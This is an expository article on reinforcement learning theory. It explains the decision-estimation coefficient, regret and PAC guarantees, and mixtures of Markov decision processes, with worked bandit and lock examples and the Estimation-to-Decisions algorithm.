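# Complexity measures for reinforcement learning and lower bounds from mixtures of Markov decision processes

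## The learning problem, worst-case guarantees and mixtures of environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment whose rules it does not know at the start. Examples include a robot learning to walk and a program learning which treatment suits which patient. The number of attempts this takes varies enormously from one kind of environment to another. A complexity measure is a number, computed from the set of environments the agent might face, that bounds how many attempts the agent needs in the worst case. The leading measure is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). Much of what theorists know about the limits of learning comes from families of hard environments that they construct. Mixtures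 are among the hardest of these. In a mixture, one of several sets of rules is chosen at random before each attempt, and the agent is not told which.

### Environments, policies and episodes

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a rule for the reward. Both rules depend only on the current state and action.

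*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a combination lock as an example. The agent starts at the beginning of a chain of states and has two actions. The good action moves it to the next state, and the bad action sends it to a dead end for the rest of the attempt. The good action may differ from state to state. The only reward, worth 1, is at the end of the chain. One attempt is an episode, and its number of steps, H, is the horizon. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every step and state. The value of a policy π in an MDP M, written fᴹ(π), is the average total reward it earns in an episode.

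An agent that acts at random opens a three-step lock one time in eight and a twenty-step lock about one time in a million. An agent that keeps track of its mistakes can open the twenty-step lock after at most twenty failed episodes, because each failure shows it the state where it went wrong, and with only two actions the other one must be right. Since both agents face the same environment, a measure of its difficulty has to refer to the best possible way of exploring it.

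Foster and colleagues work with a more general protocol, Decision Making with Structured Observations. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a decision π, then sees a reward r and an observation o. A model M assigns to every decision π a probability distribution M(π) over such pairs, and each round's pair is drawn independently from the distribution for the chosen decision. Reinforcement learning fits this protocol if each decision is a policy and each round is an episode. The reward r is then the episode's total reward, and the observation o is the trajectory, the full list of states, actions and rewards.

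When the learner observes only the reward of the arm it pulls, the problem is a bandit with A arms. This is the same as an MDP with one state and a horizon of 1. One could also describe the lock as a bandit whose arms are policies, but a twenty-step lock would have about a million arms, only one of which gives a reward. The learner can avoid trying them all because it observes the trajectory.

### Regret, PAC guarantees and the minimax standard

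The learner starts with a model class ℳ, the set of candidate environments. For example, ℳ could be all twenty-step locks, all MDPs with S states and A actions (the "tabular" case), or every environment a certain neural network can express. Realizability is the assumption that the true model M⋆ belongs to ℳ. This assumption is substantial, because guarantees that rely on it don't apply to environments outside ℳ.

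One way to score a learner is by regret, the total reward it loses compared with always playing the best policy. If it plays πᵗ in round t, and f⋆ gives values in the true environment, then

Reg(T) = Σₜ [ max f⋆(π) − f⋆(πᵗ) ],

where the maximum runs over all policies, the sum runs over the T rounds, and one averages over any randomness in the learner's choice. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") looks only at the end. In the definition that Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy within ε of the optimal value after a specified number of episodes. A robot that practises overnight in a laboratory needs only the PAC kind. A hospital that learns on its own patients pays for every mistake along the way.

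An algorithm with low regret easily yields a good final policy, because a policy picked at random from the T it used has an average shortfall of Reg(T)/T. Regret of √(AT), for instance, gives a shortfall of √(A/T), which reaches ε after A/ε² rounds. A PAC algorithm does not in general have low regret, because it may have a large shortfall in every practice episode. Steier describes a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of bad episodes for all values of ε at once and does imply a regret bound.

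Complexity measures concern the worst case. The minimax regret of a class is

min over algorithms, max over M in ℳ, of Reg(T),

that is, the regret of the best algorithm on the environment that suits it least. The minimax sample complexity is the PAC counterpart, the number of episodes the best algorithm needs on the worst environment in ℳ.

To prove an upper bound on either quantity, it is enough to find one algorithm that does well on every model in the class. A lower bound requires showing that every possible algorithm does badly on some model in the class. That model may depend on the algorithm. For example, a learner that always tries arm 1 first does well when arm 1 is the best, so showing its weakness requires a model where another arm is better. The two bounds match when they differ by at most a constant factor or, in the looser sense common in this field, by logarithmic factors.

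When an algorithm's regret bound exceeds the lower bound, the gap alone doesn't show whether the algorithm is wasteful or the lower bound is weak. Bandits provide an example. The ε-greedy rule usually plays the arm that looks best and occasionally plays a random one. Foster and Rakhlin bound its regret by roughly A^(1/3)·T^(2/3) and prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(AT). For A = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, these are about 21,500 and 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here the rule is wasteful, because the UCB algorithm, which plays the arm with the highest reward still plausible given the data, attains √(AT) up to a logarithmic factor.

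Tabular MDPs also have matching bounds. Steier gives the rate as SAH³/ε² episodes up to logarithms, which is 250,000 for ten states, two actions, five steps and ε = 0.1. Foster and Rakhlin scale rewards so that the total over an episode is at most 1, and their optimal regret of √(HSAT) implies HSA/ε² episodes. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, values grow by a factor of H and the number of episodes grows by H², which gives Steier's rate.

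These statements concern the worst environment in a class, and a typical environment can be much easier. For example, UCB's regret grows only logarithmically in T on any fixed bandit with clear gaps between the arms' mean rewards.

### Why measures from passive learning do not carry over

Supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from a given set of labelled examples, has had good complexity measures since the 1970s. The best known is the VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. As *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) recounts, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is close to optimal. For a finite class, the logarithm of its size is a similar measure. The error shrinks as the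 number of examples grows relative to this logarithm, regardless of how many possible inputs there are.

All of this assumes that the data the learner sees don't depend on its guesses. In a bandit or an MDP, the learner sees only the consequences of its own actions. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two options. One always gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise 0. Suppose the learner tries each once and from then on chooses whichever has the better average. With probability ¼, the better option gives 0 on its first try, and the learner never goes back to it. The learner then loses an average of ¼ per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Fitting the data and trusting the fit works in supervised learning, and it would work here too if the learner saw both rewards in every round.

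The size of the class is also a poor guide to how hard learning is. If a prize is behind one of a thousand doors, there are a thousand possible environments, and the natural logarithm of a thousand is about 7. A learner that could see behind all the doors at once would need one look, but a learner that opens one door per round needs about 500 rounds on average. Foster and Rakhlin state a general result of this kind for MDPs. For any number of states S, there is a class of only S models, with two actions, on which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(min{S, 2ᴴ}·T). With a million states and twenty steps, the logarithm of the class size is about 14, but the learner still needs on the order of a million episodes before its average loss becomes small. Realizability holds in both examples, but the learner can't see many possibilities at once.

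The old measures still work in one special case. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* describes supervised classification as reinforcement learning with horizon 1, two actions and a reward of 0 or 1. If the reward shows whether the learner's guess was right, the learner can also infer the reward for the other guess. This no longer holds with more actions or more steps.

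The difficulty also depends on how the agent can access the environment, not only on the class. The same work proposes a measure called the spanning capacity, which depends only on the set of policies. It proves that a bounded spanning capacity characterizes learnability when the agent can query any state and action directly, as in a simulator. When the agent has to reach states by playing, a bounded spanning capacity is not enough to guarantee learnability. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that online learning is strictly harder than learning with such a simulator. A measure for reinforcement learning has to account for how much the agent would learn from each available decision.

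### How far apart two environments look

To say how much a decision reveals, one needs a distance between the outcomes it would produce in two different environments. The literature on the decision-estimation coefficient uses the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, with probabilities p and q, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√p − √q)²,

where the sum runs over the outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. (Some authors put a factor of ½ in front.)

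For two coins with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots of the success probabilities are 0.7071 and 0.7746, and those of the failure probabilities are 0.7071 and 0.6325. The squared differences are 0.0046 and 0.0056, and their sum, D², is about 0.0101. One flip hardly tells the coins apart. For n independent flips the squared distance is 2 − 2(1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is 0.10 after ten flips and 0.80 after a hundred. As a rule of thumb, telling the coins apart takes about 1/D² flips, here around a hundred. If the gap between the success probabilities shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, D² falls to about a quarter and the number of flips roughly quadruples, which is why 1/ε² appears in many sample-complexity results.

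Foster and Rakhlin give two reasons for preferring this distance. Standard estimation methods, which try to assign high probability to the observed data, keep it small, which helps with upper bounds. The distance also limits how well any statistical test can perform, which helps with lower bounds. For example, after ten flips of one of the coins above, the two error rates of any rule for guessing which coin was flipped add up to at least 0.68.

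The distance between two environments depends on the decision, so the agent's behaviour determines how much it learns about the difference between them. Suppose two locks differ only in the good action at the last state. A policy that takes a wrong action at the first state produces identical trajectories in both, so its D² is 0. A policy that reaches the last state succeeds in one lock and fails in the other, so its D² is 2.

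### Mixtures of environments

In a mixture of MDPs, unlike in the setting so far, the true environment can change from one episode to the next. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines such a mixture, which it calls a latent MDP, as a list of n MDPs with the same states and actions, together with weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1. At the start of every episode, one MDP is drawn at random according to the weights, and the agent plays the whole episode in it without being told which one it is. Other papers have studied the same problem under the names hidden-model MDP, contextual MDP and multitask reinforcement learning.

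In the notation of the general protocol, a mixture assigns to each policy π the distribution w₁M₁(π) + … + wₙMₙ(π), a weighted average of the distributions over whole trajectories. The convex hull of a class ℳ, written co(ℳ), is the set of all mixtures of its members.

A mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP in the states the agent can see. For example, suppose a lamp has a left and a right button. With direct wiring, the left button always turns the lamp on and the right button always turns it off, while crossed wiring swaps the two. The lamp starts off, an episode consists of three presses, and each press that leaves the lamp on earns a reward of 1. Each wiring is an MDP with two states, and an agent that knows the wiring can earn 3 per episode.

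Now a fair coin chooses the wiring before each episode. Suppose the lamp is on after the first press and the agent then presses left. If its first press was also left, the wiring must be direct and the lamp stays on. If its first press was right, the wiring must be crossed and the lamp goes out. The visible state and the action are the same in both cases, but the next state also depends on the first press, which an MDP does not allow.

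An agent with memory earns ½ on average from the first press, learns the wiring from the result, and earns 1 from each of the other two presses, for an average total of 2.5. The best policy that looks only at the lamp and the step number averages 2. It can use the second press to turn the lamp on under either wiring, but the lamp then looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to guess on the third press. In a true MDP, policies with access to the full history do no better than policies that see only the current state, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

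Counting the wiring as part of the state restores the Markov property. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) uses this construction for a closely related object, where a mixture of n environments with state set S has the state set S × {1, …, n}. The agent sees only part of such a state, so the mixture is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each candidate. After every step it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of what just happened under that candidate, and rescales. With the lamp, a single press identifies the wiring. If the candidates differ only as the two coins did, one success moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.545, and the episode may well end before the agent is close to sure. According to Kwon and colleagues, earlier work on these models assumed episodes long enough to visit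 every state and action several times. They prove that with short episodes and no further assumptions, learning can take on the order of (SA)ⁿ episodes.

A mixture differs from ordinary uncertainty about a fixed environment. If the class contains just the two wirings and one of them is fixed for all episodes, the first press reveals which one it is, and the agent's expected total over a hundred episodes is 299.5 out of a possible 300. In the mixture, the wiring is redrawn every episode, so the agent has to identify it each time, and the best possible expected total is 250. The mixture is also not a member of the two-model class, so a learner that assumes realizability for that class is making a false assumption.

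Much of this disappears when each episode has a single step. An even mixture of the coins with success rates 0.5 and 0.6 is a coin with success rate 0.55, since the round has no earlier observation to learn from. For MDPs with two or more steps, co(ℳ) is usually a much richer set than ℳ. Theorists need co(ℳ) even when they believe the real environment is a plain MDP. A learner that averages its candidate models, weighted by their credibility, predicts with a member of co(ℳ). In Foster and Rakhlin's definition of the decision-estimation coefficient, the reference model, which represents the learner's current guess, ranges over co(ℳ).

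*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) defines a linear mixture MDP as a single MDP whose transition law is a weighted sum of d known laws with unknown weights. Despite the similar name, it differs from a mixture of MDPs because the averaging takes place separately at every step. If the two wirings of the lamp are averaged this way with equal weights, each press turns the lamp on with probability ½ regardless of the past, so memory doesn't help and every policy earns 1.5 on average.

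Over three left presses, the lamp in the mixture of MDPs is either on every time or off every time, each with probability ½, whereas in the linear mixture all eight sequences have probability ⅛. The lamp's state after the first press has the same distribution in both environments, but over the whole episode the squared Hellinger distance between them is 1. The two kinds of mixture also differ in how hard they are to learn. For linear mixture MDPs, Zhou and colleagues prove upper and lower regret bounds that match at dH√T up to logarithms, where T is the number of interactions. Regret therefore grows only linearly with the number of laws in the sum, whereas for latent MDPs the number of candidates appears in the exponent.

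## The decision-estimation coefficient, defined and computed on small problems

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) weighs what a decision loses against what it reveals. It is the value of a one-round game. The learner picks a probability distribution p over decisions, and an opponent who knows p then picks a model M from the class ℳ. Both players also know a reference model M̄, which plays the part of the learner's current guess about the environment. In the definition that Foster and colleagues gave in 2021, the value is

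dec_γ(ℳ, M̄) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of the average over π ∼ p of [ fᴹ(π_M) − fᴹ(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ],

where π_M is the best decision in M and γ is a positive number. The learner wants the expression in brackets to be small and the opponent wants it to be large.

The difference fᴹ(π_M) − fᴹ(π) is the regret of one round if M is the true environment. The squared Hellinger distance D² measures how different the outcome of π would be under M and under the guess M̄. The opponent wants a model in which p does badly, but is penalized if the learner's decisions would distinguish that model from M̄. Its best choice is therefore a model that resembles M̄ on the decisions the learner is likely to make but has a better decision elsewhere. The learner can counter this by putting some probability on the decisions that would distinguish such a model from M̄.

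The number γ sets the weight of information relative to reward. Suppose that under some model M the learner's distribution loses 0.1 per round, and that the average D² between M and the guess is 0.002. With γ = 10, the opponent's value from choosing M is 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. With γ = 100, it is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the opponent does better to choose a different model. The coefficient never increases as γ grows, and the rate at which it falls measures the difficulty of the class.

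The coefficient of the class, dec_γ(ℳ), is the value of the game at the worst reference model. The reference model is the learner's guess, which comes from data and changes from round to round, so a guarantee has to cover any guess the data produce. Some guesses make the game easy. For example, if the guess is that arm 3 always gives reward 1 and every other arm always gives ½, the learner can play arm 3, which tests the guess and incurs no regret if the guess is right. The learner has no such test when the guess makes all arms look alike.

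The 2021 definition takes the worst case only over reference models M̄ in ℳ, although the upper bound in the same paper requires the worst case over the convex hull co(ℳ). Foster and Rakhlin use co(ℳ). They show that, for finite classes with bounded rewards, also allowing reference models outside co(ℳ) changes little, because the coefficient at any such model is at most dec_{γ/4}(ℳ).

### A bandit with A arms

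For a bandit with no structure, one can solve the game exactly after a simplification. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two mean rewards is at most D². Replacing D² with this squared difference can only lower the penalty and raise the value of the game, so the new value is an upper bound on the DEC. Let f̂(j) be the mean reward of arm j in the reference model, and let the opponent choose the means f(j) freely.

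Suppose the learner has fixed p and the opponent wants arm i to be the best one. It maximises

f(i) − Σⱼ p(j)f(j) − γ·Σⱼ p(j)(f(j) − f̂(j))².

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the opponent lowers every other arm by 1/(2γ) and raises arm i by (1/p(i) − 1)/(2γ). The less often the learner plays an arm, the further the opponent can move it. Substituting these values gives the opponent's payoff,

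f̂(i) − Σⱼ p(j)f̂(j) + (1/p(i) − 1)/(4γ).

The opponent chooses the arm i for which this is largest. The largest payoff is at least the average payoff over arms drawn from p, and in that average the f̂ terms cancel and leave (A − 1)/(4γ). So no distribution p can hold the opponent below (A − 1)/(4γ). A distribution reaches this value if it makes the payoff the same for every arm, and the one that does so is

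p(i) = 1 / (λ + 4γ·(f̂(best) − f̂(i))),

where f̂(best) is the highest mean in the reference model and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is called inverse gap weighting, because the probability of an arm falls as its estimated gap to the best arm grows. Abe and Long proposed a version of it in 1999. Foster and Rakhlin prove that it is the exact minimiser for this form of the game.

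Take three arms with estimated means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and let γ = 10. Then λ is about 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07. To make the third arm the best, the opponent raises its mean to 0.92 and lowers the others to 0.55 and 0.45. The learner's regret under this model is about 0.36 and the penalty is about 0.31, so the opponent gains a net 0.05, which is (3 − 1)/(4·10). It would gain the same by making either of the other arms the best. Raising γ to 100 gives information more weight, so the learner needs less exploration to deter the opponent. The probabilities become roughly 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the value falls to 0.005.

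The value does not depend on the estimates, so every reference model is equally bad for this problem. It also has the right order for the original game with D². To show this, Foster and colleagues take a reference model in which every arm is a fair coin, and A alternatives, where alternative i raises the success probability of arm i to ½ + Δ. Whatever p is, the learner's regret averaged over the alternatives is at least Δ/2. Only arm i distinguishes alternative i from the reference, with D² at most 3Δ², so the average penalty is at most 3γΔ²/A. If γ is at least A/3, setting Δ = A/(12γ) gives the opponent at least A/(48γ). The coefficient therefore lies between A/(48γ) and (A − 1)/(4γ). The factor A comes from the penalty, because each pull can help rule out only one of the A alternatives.

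### From the coefficient to regret

By the definition of the game, a learner that plays the minimising p has regret in each round of at most the coefficient plus γ times the squared distance between its guess and the truth. Over T rounds, these distances add up to the total estimation error, written Est. The resulting bound is

Reg(T) ≤ T·dec_γ(ℳ) + γ·Est.

For a finite class, Est is at most on the order of the logarithm of the class size. If the coefficient is C/γ, the bound is CT/γ + γ·Est. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at γ = √(CT/Est), where it equals 2√(C·T·Est). Ignoring constants in Est, with C = 10, a million rounds and a thousand candidate models, Est is about 7, the best γ is about 1,200, and the bound is about 16,700.

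Foster and colleagues also prove that, for any γ above the order of √T, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of min{T·dec_γ, γ}, up to logarithms. In their proof, the coefficient is computed only over models whose best value is not much higher than that of the reference model. When this restricted coefficient is still of order C/γ, as with the bandit, the lower bound is of order √(CT), which is about 3,200 in the same example. The upper and lower bounds have the same form and differ mainly by the estimation term.

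The estimation term can make the upper bound too large. For the A-armed bandit, a standard method for estimating the A means has a total error of about A·log T, so the upper bound is A√(T log T), which is too large by a factor of about √A. Foster and colleagues obtain √(AT log A) with a different argument, in which the logarithm of the number of decisions replaces the estimation error. A coefficient of C/γ thus gives the right dependence on T, but the estimation error may give the upper bound the wrong dependence on other quantities, such as A.

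In some problems the coefficient falls more slowly than 1/γ. For bandits in which the decisions are points on a line and nearby points have similar rewards, it falls only like 1/√γ, and balancing the two terms gives regret of order T^(2/3).

### Decisions that reveal more than their own reward

The opposite extreme from the plain bandit is a problem in which the learner sees every arm's reward in each round, whichever arm it plays. Suppose it plays the arm with the highest mean reward under the reference model M̄. Let x be the largest Hellinger distance (not squared) between M and M̄ on the reward of any single arm. Each arm's mean differs by at most x between the two models. The best arm under M is therefore at most x better than its mean under M̄, and the chosen arm is at most x worse, so the regret is at most 2x. Every decision reveals all the rewards, so the penalty is at least γx². The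 regret minus the penalty is at most 2x − γx², which is never more than 1/γ.

The full-information bound doesn't depend on the number of arms. With a thousand arms and γ = 1,000, the bandit bound is about 0.25 and the full-information bound is 0.001. The full-information learner doesn't explore, because the decision it prefers already reveals everything. More generally, Foster and colleagues show that discarding part of the observations never lowers the coefficient and that adding observations unrelated to the environment never changes it.

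The distribution of reward noise can also help identify the best arm. Foster and Rakhlin describe a bandit in which every arm but one gives a normally distributed reward with mean ½ and variance 1, while the best arm gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise 0. A normally distributed number is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so one pull of the best arm is enough to identify it, and D² for that arm takes its maximum value of 2. Suppose all arms have normally distributed rewards in the reference model. If the learner picks an arm uniformly at random, the opponent's payoff is (1 − 1/A)/4 − 2γ/A, which is zero or less once γ reaches (A − 1)/8. The coefficient at this reference drops to 0 at a threshold instead of tapering off, and the corresponding regret is of order A times the estimation error, with no factor of √T. A penalty based only on mean rewards would not capture this effect, since the means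 differ by just ¼.

In these examples the informative decisions are also candidates for the best one, but they need not be. The "cheating code" bandit, a version of which appears in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020), has A ordinary arms and log₂A extra arms. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, the mean reward of each extra arm is 0 or −1 and gives one binary digit of the best ordinary arm's index. With 1,024 ordinary arms, ten extra arms are enough to identify the best one. The UCB algorithm never pulls the extra arms, because no model in the class makes them look better than the ordinary ones, and its regret is of order √(AT). *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* proves for its own version that the lowest-regret way to explore uses only the extra arms.

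The DEC accounts for these arms. Suppose the reference model belongs to the class, and the learner plays the reference's best arm with probability 1 − ε and a random cheating arm otherwise. If the opponent's model has a different best arm, its code differs from the reference's in at least one digit, so the penalty, again based on squared differences of means, is at least γε/log₂A. Regret in this problem is at most 2, so setting ε = 2·log₂(A)/γ makes the penalty at least as large as the regret. If the best arm is the same, the learner loses at most 2ε by sometimes playing cheating arms. The coefficient is therefore at most 4·log₂(A)/γ, and Foster and Rakhlin obtain the same order for references in the convex hull.

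### One costly decision that reveals the best arm

A simpler problem has A ordinary arms and a single informative decision, a test that gives reward 0 and returns the number of the best arm. In model Mᵢ, arm i always gives reward 1 and the other arms always give ½. The class also contains a model M₀ in which every arm gives ½ and the test returns a random number. This problem is the simplest case of a family that Foster and Rakhlin study, in which the test works only with probability β.

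Let M₀ be the reference, and let A be so much larger than γ that the chance of finding the good arm by luck is negligible. Suppose the learner takes the test with probability q and otherwise plays a random arm. If the opponent picks M₀, the learner loses ½ when it tests and the penalty is 0, so the payoff is q/2. If the opponent picks Mᵢ, the learner loses 1 when it tests and ½ when it does not, which averages (1 + q)/2. The test result almost completely separates Mᵢ from M₀, so D² is close to 2 and the payoff is (1 + q)/2 − 2γq. The learner does best when the two payoffs are equal, at q = 1/(4γ), so the coefficient at this reference is about 1/(8γ). With γ = 100, the learner tests once in 400 rounds on average and the value is 0.00125. For a plain bandit with a million arms, γ would have to be about 200 million to give the same value.

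Much of this cost arises because the learner has to pay for the test out of its own rewards. In the PAC setting, only the final choice counts. Chen, Mei and Bai (2024), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, therefore let the learner pick two distributions, q for exploring and p for the final choice. With the Hellinger distance as the penalty, as in the version that Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, use, the PAC coefficient is

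min over p and q, max over M in ℳ, of [ average over π ∼ p of (fᴹ(π_M) − fᴹ(π)) − γ · average over π ∼ q of D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

The learner is free to set p = q, so the PAC coefficient is never larger than the regret coefficient.

When the test is available, the exploring distribution can always take it. The learner can then make its final choice by drawing arm i with probability uᵢ, the probability that the test returns i under the reference model. Under Mᵢ, this choice loses (1 − uᵢ)/2 on average, and the squared Hellinger distance for the test is 2 − 2√uᵢ, which is at least 1 − uᵢ. If γ ≥ ½, the penalty is therefore at least as large as the loss under every Mᵢ, and under M₀ the final choice loses nothing. The argument works for any reference in the convex hull, so the PAC coefficient is exactly 0 for all γ ≥ ½, whereas the regret coefficient at M₀ is about 1/(8γ).

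Chen and colleagues give an inequality that bounds the gap between the two forms. A learner can explore with probability α, losing at most 1 when it does so, and otherwise play the distribution meant for the final choice. This shows that

regret coefficient at γ ≤ α + (1 − α) · PAC coefficient at γα/(1 − α), for every α between 0 and 1.

In the example with the test, setting α = 1/(2γ + 1) makes the second term zero, so the regret coefficient is at most 1/(2γ + 1) at every reference.

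Here the regret coefficient overstates the difficulty. A value of order 1/γ gives an upper bound of order √T, but a learner that takes the test in the first round and then plays the arm the test reveals has total regret of at most 1. The lower bound from the previous part doesn't contradict this, because it excludes models whose best value is far above the reference model's, and the best value is 1 in Mᵢ but ½ in M₀. A variant called the constrained DEC, which caps the information instead of subtracting a multiple of it from the regret, narrows such gaps.

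The PAC and regret coefficients differ in a harder problem that Chen and colleagues call bandits with revealing actions. For every d ≥ 1, they construct a class whose PAC coefficient is of order d/γ and whose regret coefficient is of order min{√(d/γ), 2ᵈ/γ}, up to logarithms. The square root matches the bound from their inequality. When the PAC coefficient is d/γ, the right-hand side of that inequality is at most α + d/(γα), which is smallest at α = √(d/γ). For d = 20 and γ = 10,000, the PAC coefficient is about 0.002 and the regret coefficient is about 0.045.

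They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order min{T^(2/3), √(2ᵈT)} on this class. If the goal is only a good final policy, running a low-regret algorithm and picking one of its policies at random would take on the order of 1/ε³ episodes when 2ᵈ is large, while an algorithm built for the PAC goal needs on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, the first approach would take a million episodes and the second ten thousand.

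### The modulus of continuity

The DEC is related to an older quantity in statistics, the modulus of continuity. Donoho and Liu used it in papers from 1987 and 1991 to study how accurately one can estimate a single number, such as a mean, from independent samples. The modulus at ε is the largest difference in that number between two candidate distributions whose Hellinger distance is at most ε. Since n samples are not enough to reliably distinguish distributions at a distance of about 1/√n, an error of the order of the modulus at ε = 1/√n is unavoidable. For example, when estimating a nearly fair coin's probability of heads from 100 flips, this error is of order 0.1.

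Computing the DEC also means finding an alternative that the data can hardly distinguish from the reference and that would change the answer a great deal. Foster and colleagues describe their lower bound as the counterpart of this technique for decision making. In ordinary estimation, however, the source of the data is given, and the distance between two candidates is a single number. In the DEC, the distance depends on p, which the learner chooses, and informative decisions may earn less reward. The definition therefore needs a minimum over p as well as a maximum over models.

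The modulus also sets a hard limit on the distance, whereas the DEC in this section penalizes it with weight γ. For this reason, Foster and colleagues (2023) call the constrained DEC the more direct analogue of the modulus, and their lower bounds use the same radius of about 1/√T. Their upper bounds use a larger radius, about √(log|ℳ|/T) for a finite class of |ℳ| models, and they leave open how the difficulty of estimation affects the true rate.

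## Upper-bound proofs by an algorithm that needs only a small coefficient

A class with a small decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) can be learned with low regret if its models are not too hard to estimate. Foster and colleagues prove this with one algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), that applies to every class. In each round, the learner fits a model to the past data, uses it as the reference model in the DEC game, and plays the solution.

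```
Inputs: model class ℳ, weight γ, number of rounds T, an estimation method

for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
  1. compute an estimate M̂ᵗ from the data of rounds 1 to t − 1
  2. find the distribution pᵗ that minimises, over all p,
       the max over M in ℳ of the average over π ∼ p of
       [ fᴹ(π_M) − fᴹ(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̂ᵗ(π)) ]
  3. draw a decision πᵗ from pᵗ, play it, observe reward rᵗ and observation oᵗ
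  4. add (πᵗ, rᵗ, oᵗ) to the data
```

In the bandit with estimated means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the learner can use inverse gap weighting for step 2. After each pull, it updates its estimates and computes new probabilities. Foster and colleagues compare this to certainty equivalence, the control-theory principle of fitting a model and then acting as if it were correct. A learner following this principle would always play the first arm, even if the third arm's low estimate came from a few unlucky pulls.

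### The regret bound

Let regₜ be the average regret of a decision drawn from pᵗ in the true environment M⋆, and let errₜ be the average squared Hellinger distance between M⋆(π) and M̂ᵗ(π) for the same draw. Then

regₜ = (regₜ − γ·errₜ) + γ·errₜ.

The bracket is the payoff the opponent would get in this round's game by picking M⋆. Since M⋆ belongs to ℳ, the bracket is at most the payoff from the opponent's best pick. Step 2 makes that payoff as small as possible, so it equals dec_γ(ℳ, M̂ᵗ). Summing over the rounds gives the bound from the previous section, with the coefficient taken at the learner's own estimates:

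Reg(T) ≤ T · (max over t of dec_γ(ℳ, M̂ᵗ)) + γ·Est, where Est = Σₜ errₜ.

The inequality limits how often the learner can do badly. Suppose γ = 100, the coefficient is 0.02, and the total error Est is at most 7. A round with regret 0.3 must then have an error of at least 0.28/100 = 0.0028, so there can be at most 2,500 such rounds, however long the learner plays.

The proof uses realizability only once, to bound the payoff from M⋆ by the maximum over ℳ. If the true environment is outside the class, this step fails and a small coefficient gives no guarantee. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026), which restates the scheme with a different distance, likewise requires that the set of models in the game contain the true environment and that the total estimation error stay bounded.

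The learner doesn't have to solve the game exactly. Any distribution that holds the opponent's payoff below some number g gives the same bound with g in place of the coefficient. Missing the minimum by 0.001 in every round, for example, adds at most 10 to the regret over 10,000 rounds. An explicit rule can therefore replace the minimisation in step 2, as long as one can prove a bound on the opponent's payoff.

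Foster and colleagues also analyse a version that discards implausible models before solving the game. This version keeps a model only if the model's total squared distance from the past estimates, averaged over the distributions the learner played, is below the known bound on Est. The true model passes this test with high probability. The resulting regret bound involves only models close to the reference, which brings it nearer to the lower bound. But in the bandit and reinforcement learning problems Foster and colleagues know of, the improvement seems to be only logarithmic.

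### Estimating the model while playing

The estimation method must work on data that depend on the learner's own decisions. For a finite class of N models, the exponential weights method, also called Vovk's aggregating algorithm, is enough. Every model starts with weight 1/N. After each round, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The estimate is the weighted average of the models.

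Suppose two arms each pay 0 or 1, and there are two candidate models. The arms' success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 in the first model, and 0.4 and 0.7 in the second. With equal weights on the models, the estimate is 0.5 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second. If the learner pulls the second arm and it succeeds, the weights become 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.42 and 0.58. The new estimates are 0.48 and 0.62, so pulling the second arm has also changed the estimate for the first.

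The logarithm of the class size comes from averaging over the N models. Suppose P(M) is the product of the probabilities that a model M gave to the outcomes of all T rounds. The same product for the estimate, which changes from round to round, is exactly the average of P(M) over the N models, because the weights are always proportional to the products so far. Since every P(M) is non-negative, this average is at least P(M⋆)/N, where M⋆ is the true model. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, so the estimate's total loss exceeds that of the true model by at most log N.

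It remains to convert this loss into Hellinger distance. If the true outcome distribution in a round is p and the estimated one is q, the average excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q). Since −log x ≥ 1 − x for every positive x, setting x = √(q/p) shows that

Σ p·log(p/q) ≥ 2 − 2·Σ √(pq) = D²(p, q).

The expected value of Est is therefore at most log N. Foster and colleagues also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Est is at most log N + 2·log(1/δ). For a thousand models, the first bound is 6.9, and the second is 16.1 for δ = 0.01.

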